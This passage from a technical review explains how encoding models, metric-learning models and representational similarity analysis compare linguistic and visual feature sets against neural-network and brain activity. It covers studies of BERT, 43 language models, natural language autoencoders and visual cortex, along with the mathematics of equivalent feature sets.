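In *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024) predict a different target, the distances between activations, which make up a layer's representational geometry. They ask which features increase the distances between sentences.

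The method has five steps:

1. Run a set of sentences through the network and record one row of activations for each.
2. Calculate the squared distance between the rows for every pair of sentences.
3. For each pair and each feature k, set Δₖ to 1 if the sentences differ on that feature and 0 if they don't.
4. Choose a weight for each feature so that the predicted squared distances come close to the actual ones.
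5. Test the predictions on held-out data, then shuffle one feature at a time to see how much the predictions worsen.

In general, the predicted squared distance is

d² = ΔᵀWΔ

where the matrix W may include interactions between features. W has to be positive semidefinite, which guarantees that no squared distance is negative. In the BERT study, Jalouzot and colleagues left out the interactions, so the formula becomes

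d² = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₘΔₘ

with no negative weights. Suppose clause type has a weight of 9 and tense a weight of 4. "He smiles" and "Who smiles?" then have a predicted squared distance of 9, and "He smiles" and "Who smiled?" have one of 13. The researchers fit the weights by ridge regression.

These weights are closely related to those of an ordinary encoding model. If activations are weighted sums of features coded as 0 or 1, changing one feature shifts the activations by that feature's vector of weights, one per unit, and the squared length of the shift is the sum of the squared weights. If the vectors for different features are at right angles, their squared lengths add up, and each feature's squared length is its weight in the distance model. A feature therefore gets a large weight if it shifts the activations a long way, whether through one unit or hundreds. As with the pooled R²,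 units with a large variance count for more.

Jalouzot and colleagues generated sentences from handwritten grammars, which let them control which features varied together. One dataset has 522 short sentences described by 9 features. Two others have 7,680 sentences and 14 features each, and cover relative clauses and agreement between distant words. The fourth combines these phenomena with several more. For each sentence, they took BERT's activations at a special token that summarizes the whole input.

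Whether a short sentence was a statement or a question mattered most in every layer, followed by the type of subject ("he" or "the boy"), tense, and grammatical person. Tense became more important in the middle of the network and peaked at layer 5, while person had a significant effect only from layer 7. In the longer sentences, the importance of where a relative clause attaches rose across three orders of magnitude at layer 5. In layer 7, sentences clustered by the subject's grammatical number, then within each cluster by attachment site, and within those groups by main verb.

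Linear probes did not detect any of these changes, because they could decode each of the top four features almost perfectly from every layer. The order of the features for short sentences was the same in 25 versions of BERT trained from different random starting points. In an untrained BERT, the importance of each feature stayed nearly constant across layers, so the changes in the trained network result from training.

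Jalouzot and colleagues also compared their model of a whole layer's distances with models of the distances in single units. The whole-layer model scored higher, which they take as a sign that some of the information is distributed over many units. They may be right, but the whole-layer model would score higher even without distributed information, because unexplained variation partly averages out when distances are summed.

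Suppose a feature splits sentences into two equal groups and explains 5 percent of the variance in each of 768 units. If the rest of the variation is normally distributed and independent between units, the feature explains about 49 percent of the variance in the layer's squared distances. The R² of a distance model therefore isn't comparable with the R² of an ordinary encoding model. It measures how well features account for which sentences are unusually close or far apart, and they can do this well while leaving most of the activity unexplained.

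In layer 5, many individual units fell into four groups, each dominated by one feature: clause type, subject type, tense, or whether the subject is animate. A fifth group had no clearly dominant feature. Some grammatical features therefore have dedicated units at that depth, at least for these simple sentences.

### Comparing 43 language models

In *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024, revised 2026), Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues used the method on 43 language models with 100 million to 14 billion parameters. The models range from GPT-2 to recent families such as Qwen3 and Ministral 3, and include some that aren't transformers. The sentences are those in the relative-clause dataset, now described by 12 features.

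The revised method allows interactions and chooses the weights that maximize the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual distances, which compares only the order of the sentence pairs from closest to farthest. On held-out sentences, the correlation was about 0.2 in the first and last layers and between 0.5 and 0.7 in the middle. These networks have no measurement noise, so even in the best layers, much of the ordering depends on something that the 12 features or the form of the model doesn't capture.

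Jalouzot and colleagues call a layer's list of feature importances its linguistic signature. To compare models with different numbers of layers, they stretched one model's sequence of signatures to align with another's. They then fitted a second distance model to whole language models instead of sentences, using properties such as size and release date instead of grammatical features.

Release date best predicted how similar two models were, followed by model family. Parameter count, amount of training text and number of layers mattered less, and architecture type contributed little. In one comparison, a layer of the transformer Pythia-6.9B had a signature close to that of a layer in Mamba-790M, which is smaller and has a different architecture. The signature of a layer in the transformer Qwen3-4B was much further away. Release date stands in for many changes in design and training data that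 happened together, so the study doesn't show which of them matters.

The study's conclusions are narrower because it uses activations from the full stop at the end of each sentence, the only token that follows all of the words. The researchers also tried joining the activations of all the tokens, but dropped that version because the identity of particular tokens determined the distances. Grammatical features may therefore organise the activations at the full stop without organising most of the layer's activity.

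They also left out four Pythia models after looking at the results. The fits for the three smallest were close to chance and did not recover the main grammatical contrasts. The fourth had a profile unlike those of neighbouring models in its family, so they suspected a corrupted file. These may be good reasons, but excluding a model because it differs from others in its family biases the results towards finding similarity within families.

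Jalouzot and colleagues test newer and larger models than Shen and colleagues do, but on generated sentences with a single type of construction. They list this as a limitation, along with the possibility that a model relies on variables outside their feature set. They also note that a feature could have little importance for a whole layer even if a small mechanism in that layer computes it perfectly.

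### Written descriptions as features

The evidence from comparing named feature sets still comes mostly from small or older networks. BERT dates from 2018 and wav2vec2 from 2020, and the newer models in the 43-model study have at most 14 billion parameters. Researchers studying the largest language models have instead used a related method, describing activations in ordinary language and scoring each description by how well it predicts those activations.

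In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced an early version of this approach that describes one unit at a time. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) applies the procedure to sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few entries from a learned dictionary. A language model reads a description of what activates an entry, then predicts, on a scale from 0 to 10, how strongly the entry will respond to each part of a text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. This is an encoding model in which the language model converts the text into a feature and no weights are fitted to the network.

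Explained variance has the same weakness as any predictive test. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, a predictive score can't distinguish a label that describes what a direction in the activations does from one that describes something correlated with it. A label that describes only a correlate may fail when the data change.

If every dictionary entry had a good description, a language model could use the descriptions to simulate every entry's activations. The research group EleutherAI describes a more demanding test, in which researchers put these simulated activations back into the network and check whether it behaves as before. One obstacle is that the sparse autoencoder itself doesn't reconstruct the network's activations perfectly.

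In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use text to describe a layer's entire activation at one token. One language model, the verbalizer, receives the activation and writes a few short paragraphs. A second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and predicts the activation. They train the two models together to reduce the squared error, and report the fraction of variance explained, which is the pooled R² after scaling every activation to the same length. Their systems, trained on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, reach 0.6 to 0.8.

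These scores are high compared with those of ordinary encoding models, but they aren't evidence of the same thing, because an encoding model requires features defined without reference to the network. The verbalizer receives the activation as input, and training rewards it for writing whatever helps the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that the objective does not require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. They rely on the starting point of training and a penalty to keep the descriptions in understandable English.

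The first stage of training contains an encoding model in the usual sense. Claude Opus 4.5 summarises passages of text without seeing any activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from these summaries. Separately, the verbalizer learns to write such summaries from activations. After this stage, the complete system typically explains 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. The later gain comes from training both parts together, so it doesn't show that the descriptions have become twice as accurate.

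The reconstructor is also far more flexible than a linear regression. It starts as a copy of the network under study, cut off at the layer in question. If the description simply repeated the original passage, the reconstructor could process that passage as the network did and produce nearly the same activation. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives this as an example of a degenerate solution. Such a description would score well but explain nothing about what the network had extracted from the text. A flexible regression from pixels to brain activity has the same problem.

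Descriptions can also score well on reconstruction while containing false statements. In the experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a passage about a historical dynasty might lead to a description that names a king who does not appear in the text. A reconstructor can still use the correct theme, and the invented king may do little harm to the reconstruction or may even help convey the theme. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) therefore scores the descriptions' usefulness, false claims and writing quality separately from reconstruction.

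Bazzani and Mossing tested whether better reconstruction goes along with more informative descriptions. They trained 12 autoencoders on Qwen3-8B, using three random seeds for each of four versions of the method, and evaluated the descriptions at intervals. In one evaluation, the network had to answer a mathematics problem without writing out its reasoning, and a judge checked whether the description mentioned a plausible method of solution. In another, they tested whether the descriptions revealed the period in which a passage of prose was written.

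Scores on all the evaluations improved over the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the scores for mathematics and historical period declined, although reconstruction kept improving. The scores for guessing a blog author's age and for detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer stayed flat. The score for revealing a secret word that a network had been trained to conceal kept improving for most of the training.

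Premise 3 of the argument for comparing feature sets is that a description closer to what the network represents tends to explain more variance. This premise thus held early in training but partly failed later. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a fact about the network's reasoning may contribute too little to the reconstruction to stay in a short description. A detail that predicts the activation better, but is less useful to someone investigating the network, can replace it.

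## Comparing feature sets of different size and richness

One feature set can predict activations better than another simply because it describes the input in more detail. Ivanova and colleagues therefore advise researchers to check that the sets are commensurable, meaning close enough in complexity for a fair comparison. In their extreme example, one set contains every letter of every word in a sentence and the other contains only syntactic labels. The letters would almost certainly predict a network's activations better, but this would reveal little about what the network represents.

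In a text network, the letters of the input determine the tokens, and the tokens determine every activation, so a flexible enough mapping from the letters can predict the activations perfectly. This holds whether the network tracks grammar, tracks topic or has random weights, so the letters' success doesn't help a researcher choose between hypotheses.

### What held-out data can't prevent

Testing on held-out data protects well against useless columns. If a researcher adds p columns of random noise to an unpenalised regression with n independent rows, the held-out squared error rises by a fraction of about p/n, which lowers the score. Shen and colleagues fitted their speech models on about 184,000 frames. Even if correlations made these equivalent to only 20,000 independent frames, 100 columns of noise would raise the error by 0.5 percent.

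Extra columns that carry real information about the input raise the held-out score. Suppose a layer's activity depends equally on 1,000 independent properties of the input, and a feature set consists of random mixtures of those properties. On average, 25 mixtures explain 2.5 percent of the variance in held-out data, and 100 mixtures explain 10 percent. But the larger set isn't a better hypothesis about the layer, since both sets are random.

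A larger set may also contain a smaller one. If one set has a column for every word and the other has a single column marking function words, the single column is the sum of the columns for "the", "of", "and" and so on. With enough data, the word columns will therefore do at least as well. If the layer responds only to whether a word is a function word, the two sets tie. A near tie between a very large set and a very small one is evidence in favour of the small one, even if the large one explains slightly more variance.

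### Reducing the lexical set

Shen and colleagues measured how much the size of a feature set mattered in their own study, where the lexical set had 100 columns and the acoustic set had 25. They reduced the word embeddings with principal component analysis, which replaces a set of columns with fewer columns that preserve as much of the variation as possible. They then refitted the encoding model of the original wav2vec2 and measured the lexical set's contribution again. With 25 columns, the lexical set kept on average about 57 percent of its full contribution, and with 10 columns about 29 percent. They conclude that a substantial part of the contribution reflects the number of dimensions rather than lexical content alone.

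The content of the columns matters as well as their number. If the columns were interchangeable, 25 of them would keep 25 percent of the contribution and 10 would keep 10 percent, but the first 10 components account for about 2.9 percent each, the next 15 for about 1.9 percent each, and the last 75 for about 0.6 percent each. The reduction also keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most, which may not be the ones most relevant to the network, so a different choice of 25 columns might have kept more than 57 percent.

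Matching dimensions doesn't necessarily make the comparison fairer. Words differ in far more than 25 ways, so a set cut to 25 columns no longer fully expresses the hypothesis that the layer tracks words. To measure how much of the activity varies with the words in any way, a researcher should use the full set. Equal sizes are more appropriate for deciding which set explains more of the activity with the same number of dimensions.

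A researcher can avoid choosing one size by plotting each set's score against its number of columns. If one set scores highest at every size, its lead doesn't depend on the choice of size. Shen and colleagues reduced only the lexical set, so their experiment doesn't show whether the lexical set would still contribute more than the grammar set if the two were the same size.

The largest feature set doesn't always contribute the most. The speaker set has about 250 columns, more than any other in the study, but in the original wav2vec2 it contributes less than the 25 acoustic measurements. The difference in size can't explain this result, because extra columns would have raised the speaker set's contribution.

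### Graded and one-hot features

Sets with the same number of columns can also differ in richness. Shen and colleagues compared their usual phone probabilities with a one-hot code, which has a one for a single phone and zeros for the rest. The probabilities consistently explained more of the variance in the activations than the one-hot code did. Decoding probes also had a higher R² for the probabilities.

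A model with one-hot features can predict only one pattern of activation per phone. A frame with probabilities of 0.6 for "s" and 0.4 for "z" gets the same prediction as one that is almost certainly "s". Shen and colleagues attribute the lower score to this lost information. But it may not be phonetic. The software may be unsure because the speaker is moving from one sound to the next, or because of an accent or background noise. The better score for probabilities therefore doesn't show that the layer represents phones by degrees.

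In the main experiment, the phonetic features are probabilities and the part-of-speech features are hard labels, so part of any advantage the phonetic features show could come from this difference in format. A researcher could check this by converting the phone probabilities to hard labels, or by using software that gives probabilities for the parts of speech.

### Linear and flexible mappings

Suppose y is a speaker's pitch relative to that speaker's average, with values spread symmetrically around zero. One feature set contains y, and another contains y², which measures how unusual the pitch is in either direction. With plenty of data, the explained variance would be:

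| Unit's activation | Linear, from y | Linear, from y² | Flexible, from y | Flexible, from y² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows y² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Follows y | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The linear models distinguish the two hypotheses for both units. A flexible model can square y itself, so the two feature sets score the same for the unit that follows y². In general, if Y_B is a function of Y_A, a flexible enough model can learn that function, so Y_A never scores lower than Y_B, and if each set is a function of the other, they score the same.

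Ivanova and colleagues write that when one set determines the other, comparing them with an unboundedly flexible mapping "provides no insight whatsoever". This is right when each set determines the other, but slightly too strong when only one does. For example, squaring removes the sign of y, so no mapping from y² can predict the unit that follows y. Because y determines y², y was certain to do at least as well, but the size of its lead still shows that the unit's activity depends on the sign.

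Holdgraf and colleagues note that nonlinear models of brain activity are harder to interpret, need more data, and may still miss the true relation. These practical drawbacks are another reason to put the nonlinear steps into the features and keep the mapping linear.

A linear mapping doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because an encoding model's flexibility depends on both the features and the mapping. When the features have one column per word, linear regression can fit any function of word identity, including the effect of any grammatical label that the word determines.

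Fitting both kinds of mapping can help show why one feature set does better. If its lead disappears under a moderately flexible mapping, the two sets probably contain similar information in different forms. If the lead remains, the weaker set probably lacks information that the stronger one has, although the flexible mapping may have had too little data.

### Dimensionality in models of visual cortex

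When neuroscientists predict brain activity from an artificial network's activations, each layer is a feature set with thousands of columns. A high score may mean that the network and the brain process images similarly, or only that the layer is rich enough to predict many kinds of activity.

Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, tested the effect of richness on 568 layers from 46 image-recognition networks. They measured each layer's effective dimensionality,

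ED = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where the λs are the variances along the layer's principal components. Three components with equal variance give an ED of 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5. The λs came from each layer's responses to 10,000 photographs.

They then used the layers to predict 168 recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. The monkeys had seen 3,200 images, and the researchers tested the predictions on held-out images. Layers with a higher ED predicted the recordings better. Layers with a higher ED also better predicted fMRI data from four people who viewed 810 objects. The relation was weaker in several lower visual areas and absent in the macaque primary visual cortex (V1).

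The number of columns can't explain this relation, because Elmoznino and Bonner reduced every layer to 1,000 components before fitting the regressions. The relation also appeared when they compared the same layer across differently trained networks, and among untrained networks. So two feature sets with the same number of columns may still differ in a way that affects their scores.

Their simulations suggest this is because a low-dimensional model has to contain just the right dimensions to predict the brain well, while a high-dimensional one can succeed with a looser match because it covers more possibilities. They expect high-dimensional networks to generally predict better even if the brain's representation is low-dimensional. A network's high score is therefore weak evidence that the brain shares the network's rich representation.

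Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, separate two influences on the score. For each principal component i of the features, λᵢ is the variance of the features along it and Wᵢ is the share of the brain response that lies along it. After fitting on p inputs, the expected prediction error, as a fraction of the total, is

error(p) = Σ Wᵢ Eᵢ(p), where Eᵢ(p) = κ² / [(1 − γ)(pλᵢ + κ)²]

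κ and γ are the same for every component and depend on the λs, the penalty and p. Eᵢ is the fraction of the response along component i that the model does not predict. It is 1 when there are no data, and for a given amount of data it is smaller for components with more variance. A feature set therefore predicts well from limited data if the response lies mostly along its high-variance components.

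For example, suppose a model fails to predict 10 percent of the response along a high-variance component and 80 percent of the response along a low-variance one. If 60 percent of the total response lies along the high-variance component and the rest along the other, the total error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38. If the shares are reversed, the error is 0.52. The eigenvalues λ, and hence the effective dimensionality, are the same in both cases, but the features align differently with the response.

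Canatar and colleagues applied this theory to 516 layers from 32 networks. To find out why training improves predictions of IT activity, they combined the λs of a trained ResNet50 (a widely used image-recognition network) with the alignment of an untrained one, and vice versa. They then calculated the error for each combination. The trained network's alignment gave a low error with either set of λs. Training therefore helped by making the network's main directions of variation correspond better to the brain's responses, rather than by spreading the variation over more dimensions. This is evidence that dimensionality alone doesn't explain the networks' success.

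The answer was different for V1. Early layers predicted its activity better than late ones because of their λs, which gave them this advantage no matter which layer's alignment Canatar and colleagues paired them with. This result is less certain than the one for IT because the V1 data included only 135 images.

The two studies differ on how general the link with effective dimensionality (ED) is. Canatar and colleagues found no strong correlation between ED and prediction error when they used all of a layer's activations, but found a fairly strong one in IT when they averaged each feature over all positions in the image, as Elmoznino and Bonner had done. This averaging generally made the predictions worse, which suggests it discards useful information. Elmoznino and Bonner report that the relation persists without averaging but is weaker.

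Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of networks. Elmoznino and Bonner used convolutional networks, mostly of one type, and they warn that architecture affects ED in ways unrelated to what a network has learned. Canatar and colleagues included transformers and a wider range of architectures. The link seems real for similar networks, but researchers can't use ED as a common scale to correct the scores of arbitrary feature sets.

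### General usefulness in models of language

Language models raise the same issue. Some neuroscientists explain these models' success at predicting brain activity with predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what comes next and learns from its errors. Language models learn by predicting words, so they and the brain might work alike. *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2023) presents evidence for the theory from fMRI data on 304 people listening to stories. Adding representations of upcoming words to a language model's features improved the predictions of brain activity.

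Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, argue that the evidence from encoding models doesn't favour this explanation. They used 97 language representations to predict fMRI data from five people, each of whom had listened to about five hours of podcasts for fitting the models. The representations came from word embeddings, language models, translation systems and networks that label words, for instance by part of speech. Antonello and Huth then compared each representation's score on the brain data with three other measures:

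| Measure of the representation | Correlation with its score on brain data |
|---|---|
| How well it predicts the next word | 0.847 |
| How well it predicts the other representations | 0.864 |
| How well it predicts a representation from an English-to-German translation system | 0.780 |

The correlation with next-word prediction doesn't by itself show that the brain predicts words. By the same reasoning, the correlation with the translation system would suggest that the brain translates English into German, but none of the participants spoke fluent German. Antonello and Huth propose that a representation succeeds at all of these tasks when it contains many kinds of generally useful information about language. They call the ability to predict other representations generality. When measuring it, they compressed the information for each representation to 20 dimensions so that large representations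 wouldn't have an automatic advantage.

Antonello and Huth acknowledge that the correlations don't establish their explanation either. Generality and next-word prediction had statistically indistinguishable correlations with the brain score. The 97 representations also came from only 14 sources, and many were layers of the same networks, so they provide less evidence than 97 independent representations would.

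A comparison within GPT-2 Small is more informative because all its layers have 768 units. Later layers predict the next word better, but the ninth of the 12 layers predicted brain activity best. When Antonello and Huth combined features from the ninth and twelfth layers in one model, the twelfth explained no significant variance beyond the ninth anywhere in the cortex. Better next-word prediction therefore doesn't by itself make a layer better at predicting brain activity. The experiment doesn't refute predictive coding, since the brain might predict something more abstract than words or make predictions in ways that fMRI can't detect.

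Features of a future word can predict brain activity before the word begins, but the interpretation of this result is also open to dispute. *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026) discusses a study by Schönmann and colleagues, who found that dependencies within natural language can explain the result. Neighbouring words are related, so a future word's features also carry information about the words the listener has already heard.

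There is also evidence that language models' scores depend on more than size. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) describes a method that rewrites a model's activations as a hierarchy of sparse features, few of which are active at once, and adds a measure of how surprising each word is. The main, general features, rather than the idiosyncratic ones, predicted brain responses. The study interprets this as a deeper correspondence between models and brains than accuracy alone implies. This result is evidence against the idea that the models succeed because some of their many dimensions happen to fit. But it is compatible with Antonello and Huth's explanation, because we would expect two systems that process language to share general features, even if their mechanisms differ.

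### Baselines for size and richness

Researchers can use random features to measure how much a feature set benefits from its size, but the result depends on the kind of random features they use. The shuffled columns that Shen and colleagues used carry no information about the input, so they control for overfitting but don't show how well an arbitrary, informative set of the same size would predict the network's activity.

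For word embeddings, a stronger baseline gives each word its own random list of 100 numbers, used every time the word occurs. If a layer's average activations for 5,000 equally common words were unrelated to one another, these random features would explain about 2 percent of the variance between words. In real text, a few very common words make up much of the sample, so the share could be much higher. Any advantage fastText had over this baseline would come from how its numbers relate words to one another, not from having 100 numbers per word. The researcher could also hold some words out of the fitting data entirely. Random lists can't predict activations for those words, but fastText might, because it gives similar words similar numbers.

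When a network supplies the features, as in brain studies, an untrained copy can serve as a baseline with the same architecture and number of units. But the untrained copy is less rich, since Elmoznino and Bonner found that training raises effective dimensionality. A better score after training could therefore come from richness or from alignment, and Canatar and colleagues' exchange of λs helps distinguish the two.

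When studying a network, the researcher can fit the same encoding models to its trained and untrained versions. If the lexical set's lead over the syntactic set is as large in an untrained BERT as in the trained one, the lead doesn't reflect anything BERT learned. Subtracting the untrained scores from the trained ones isn't an exact correction, because the advantage of a large set depends on how the activity is distributed, and training changes that distribution.

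A ranking can also change as the amount of fitting data grows. In one of Canatar and colleagues' analyses of IT, a late layer of the network ResNet18 had the lowest error of the selected layers with little data and the highest with a lot. But collecting more data doesn't remove the advantage of richness. A small sample puts a large set at a disadvantage because the model has many weights to estimate. This disadvantage shrinks as the sample grows, so the ranking with unlimited data favours large sets the most.

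Researchers who want to penalise a feature set for complexity can use the whole learning curve instead of its end point. Ivanova and colleagues mention a related approach by Voita and Titov for decoding probes, based on minimum description length. It measures how many bits are needed to transmit the target values using the probe. A mapping that needs many examples before it predicts well requires more bits, even if its final accuracy is high. Applied to encoding models, this approach would favour a small set that predicts well from few examples, though the result would still depend on the format of the features and the type of mapping.

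Comparing nested models, where one contains all the features of the other, is most informative when adding a small feature set to a large one raises the score. If the score rises after 100 lexical columns are added to a handful of syntactic ones, this shows only that the syntactic labels were incomplete. When a few syntactic columns improve on a large lexical set, their number can't explain the gain, though they may be filling gaps in the lexical set's description of the words. The comparison of GPT-2's layers avoids this difference in size because each layer contributes 768 columns.

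## What the winning feature set does and does not identify

Suppose the phonetic features outperform every rival set, and the size of the set doesn't explain the lead. This doesn't show that the layer represents phones, because a researcher could rewrite the phone columns as a different list of features that predicts every activation equally well. The neuroscientist Jörn Diedrichsen coined the term "feature fallacy" for concluding from a model's good fit that the network encodes that model's particular features. Kriegeskorte and Douglas consider the mistake somewhat persistent in neuroscience.

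### Different features, identical predictions

Let Y be a feature table with p columns, and let Q be an invertible p × p matrix. Each column of the new table YQ is a weighted sum of the old columns, and multiplying by Q⁻¹ restores the old table. Without a penalty, the weights for Y are W = (YᵀY)⁻¹YᵀX, and the weights for YQ are

W′ = (QᵀYᵀYQ)⁻¹QᵀYᵀX = Q⁻¹(YᵀY)⁻¹YᵀX = Q⁻¹W

For new inputs with features Y_new, the second model predicts

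Y_new Q W′ = Y_new Q Q⁻¹ W = Y_new W

which is exactly what the first model predicts. Held-out data therefore can't separate the two feature sets, however many inputs the researcher collects.

One unit's activations for n inputs are a point in a space with n axes, one per input. Each feature column is a direction in the same space, and the weighted sums of the columns form a flat subspace, such as a plane for two features. Regression projects the point onto that subspace, which means it finds the nearest point in it. Multiplying by Q changes the directions used to describe the subspace but not the subspace itself, so regression finds the same nearest point.

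Gardner and Liu (2019) give this derivation and an illustration in *Inverted Encoding Models Reconstruct an Arbitrary Model Response, Not the Stimulus*. They simulated 100 voxels containing neurons that each respond most to one orientation of a striped pattern. Their encoding model had eight features, hypothetical "channels" that also each preferred one orientation. They then multiplied these channels by an invertible matrix to make channels with two preferred orientations about 67 degrees apart. The two models explained exactly the same variance, although no simulated neuron had two preferred orientations. Channels made with a matrix of random numbers also explained the same variance.

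The two-unit layer discussed earlier, with activations 3a and b, shows what this means for a comparison. Let a be a speaker's pitch and b the loudness, uncorrelated and each with a variance of 1. A second researcher uses

c = (a + b)/√2 and d = (a − b)/√2

and calls c "vocal effort", because it is high when the voice is both high and loud. Both pairs of features predict the layer perfectly, but the features score differently one at a time:

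| Feature | Explained variance |
|---|---|
| Pitch (a) | 0.9 |
| Loudness (b) | 0.1 |
| Vocal effort (c) | 0.5 |
| Pitch relative to loudness (d) | 0.5 |

The first researcher reports that one property dominates the layer, and the second reports two equally important properties. Neither has made an error, because the scores and weights of single columns depend on which columns represent the feature set. The score of the whole set depends only on the subspace its columns span, so it stays the same when they are replaced by others that span the same subspace.

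### Why the penalty is part of the hypothesis

The ridge penalty on squared weights rules out some of the rewritings, but not rotations, the matrices for which QᵀQ = I. If Q is a rotation, the weights Q⁻¹W have the same sum of squares as W. Every possible fit then has the same squared error and the same penalty with either feature set, so the predictions agree for any λ. The change from (a, b) to (c, d) is a rotation. The unit with activation 3a has a weight of 3 on a, or a weight of 3/√2 on each of c and d, and the squared weights sum to 9 either way.

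Other invertible matrices do change the penalised predictions. The pair (a, a + b) spans the same plane as (a, b). If the penalty λ equals the number of rows used for fitting, which is very strong, the explained variance is:

| Unit's activation | From (a, b) | From (c, d) | From (a, a + b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| a − b | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Without the penalty, every entry would be 1.

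To see where the differences come from, recall that ridge regression amounts to assuming in advance that the weights are independent and have the same typical size. With the features (a, a + b) and independent weights v₁ and v₂, a unit's activation is

v₁a + v₂(a + b) = (v₁ + v₂)a + v₂b

The weight on b is also part of the weight on a, so this model favors solutions in which units that respond positively to a also respond positively to b. This improves its predictions for a unit that follows a + b and worsens them for a unit that follows a − b. Researchers who use the same plane with different penalties are therefore making different claims about how units combine the features.

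Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte turn this into a general condition. Let Ω be the assumed covariance matrix of the weights across units, and let G be the second-moment matrix of the activations, which has one row and one column per input. Each entry of G is the product of the activations for two inputs, averaged over the units. If the activations are weighted sums of the features, the model predicts

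G = YΩYᵀ

Two feature sets therefore express the same hypothesis whenever

Y₁Ω₁Y₁ᵀ = Y₂Ω₂Y₂ᵀ

With the ordinary ridge penalty, both Ωs are scalar multiples of the identity matrix. Any rotation Q then satisfies the condition because YQQᵀYᵀ = YYᵀ.

The condition doesn't determine the number of features. Replacing b with two identical columns, each equal to b/√2, leaves G unchanged. It also doesn't determine whether the features are correlated. A strong feature 2a and a weaker, uncorrelated feature b give the same G as (2a + b)/√2 and (2a − b)/√2, which are equally strong and have a correlation of 0.6. Kriegeskorte and Douglas show three such feature pairs that predict the same distribution of activity, and conclude that a good fit is evidence for the distribution but not for any one of the pairs.

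In practice, which condition applies depends on how the columns are scaled and how much data there is. The usual rescaling of the columns can undo the equivalence. If a and b have a correlation of 0.8, then c has a variance of 1.8 and d a variance of 0.2, so rescaling them enlarges d relative to c and changes the hypothesis. In a sample as large as the wav2vec2 study's, the penalty probably matters little, so the comparison is mostly between subspaces, and nearly any invertible Q will leave the result unchanged.

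### Three methods and one matrix

Researchers also test representational hypotheses with pattern component modelling and representational similarity analysis (RSA). Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte show that both depend on the same matrix G.

| Method | What it predicts | What the researcher fits |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding model with a penalty | Each unit's activations | A weight for every feature and unit, and λ |
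| Pattern component modelling | The probability of the observed activations, given G | The strength of the signal and of the noise |
| RSA | The distances between activations | Usually one scaling factor |

Pattern component modelling never estimates the weights. It treats each unit's activations as a draw from a normal distribution whose covariance is G plus noise, and asks how probable the data are under each hypothesis. RSA, like metric-learning encoding models, tests how well each hypothesis predicts the distances between the activations for different inputs. For inputs i and j, the squared distance per unit is

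dᵢⱼ = Gᵢᵢ − 2Gᵢⱼ + Gⱼⱼ

so G determines all the distances.

Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte compared the methods on simulated brain data for which they knew the true model. The simulations imitated three experiments, which used five finger movements, 31 chords of finger movements, and 96 images. In the image experiment, the rival models were the seven layers of an image-recognition network. In each simulation, the methods chose between the true model and one alternative. Pattern component modelling chose correctly most often, but it led the best version of RSA by at most 3 percentage points and penalised encoding models by at most 2. It had an advantage because the simulated data met all its assumptions.

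Encoding models without a penalty were much worse at distinguishing between feature sets. Their accuracy was highest with only two, three and five features in the three experiments, and fell to chance when each model had enough features to fit any pattern over the tested conditions, because all the models then span the same space. With a penalty, adding features improved accuracy.

The methods agree in this way only when the penalty has some influence. Suppose a noise-free layer has hundreds of units whose weights on a are typically three times as large as those on b. The feature sets (a, b) and (3a, b) predict different distances, and the second scores higher under RSA. An encoding model fitted to plenty of data gives both sets an R² of 1, because it can learn any weights. RSA and pattern component modelling can therefore test how strongly a layer of an artificial network expresses each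 feature in cases where comparing R² can't.

Neither regression nor RSA is better at choosing models in general. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) compared them on simulated responses. When the responses came from the representational geometry through a linear readout, regression chose the right model 97.1 percent of the time and one form of RSA did so 99.0 percent of the time, which was not a significant difference. With a nonlinear readout, the figures were 95.9 and 99.0 percent, a significant difference. But when the responses were direct weighted sums of the features, regression significantly outperformed a version of RSA that uses only the rank order of the distances.

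### Feature sets that can be told apart

The equivalence does not hold for phonetic and grammatical features. Only the phonetic columns change within a word, so the two sets span different spaces, and comparing their scores is informative.

The ambiguity lies within each feature set. Suppose the only sounds are "s", "z", "t" and "d". One table describes them with a column for each sound. Another has columns for voicing (whether the vocal folds vibrate, as in "z" and "d"), manner (whether the airflow continues, as in "s" and "z", or stops), their product, and a constant. If voicing and manner are coded as +1 and −1 and every column of the second table is divided by 2, the second table is a rotation of the first. Fitting an encoding model with an ordinary penalty therefore cannot show whether the layer represents four separate phones or voicing, manner and their interaction.

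But if a researcher drops the product column, the remaining features span a smaller space and represent a stronger hypothesis, that the effects of voicing and manner simply add up. If a unit responds only to "z" and the four sounds are equally common, voicing and manner explain two thirds of its variance, while the phone columns explain all of it. If the smaller set did as well as the phone columns for every unit, that would be evidence about how the layer organises sounds. It still wouldn't single out voicing and manner as the features, since any two independent mixtures of them would do as well.

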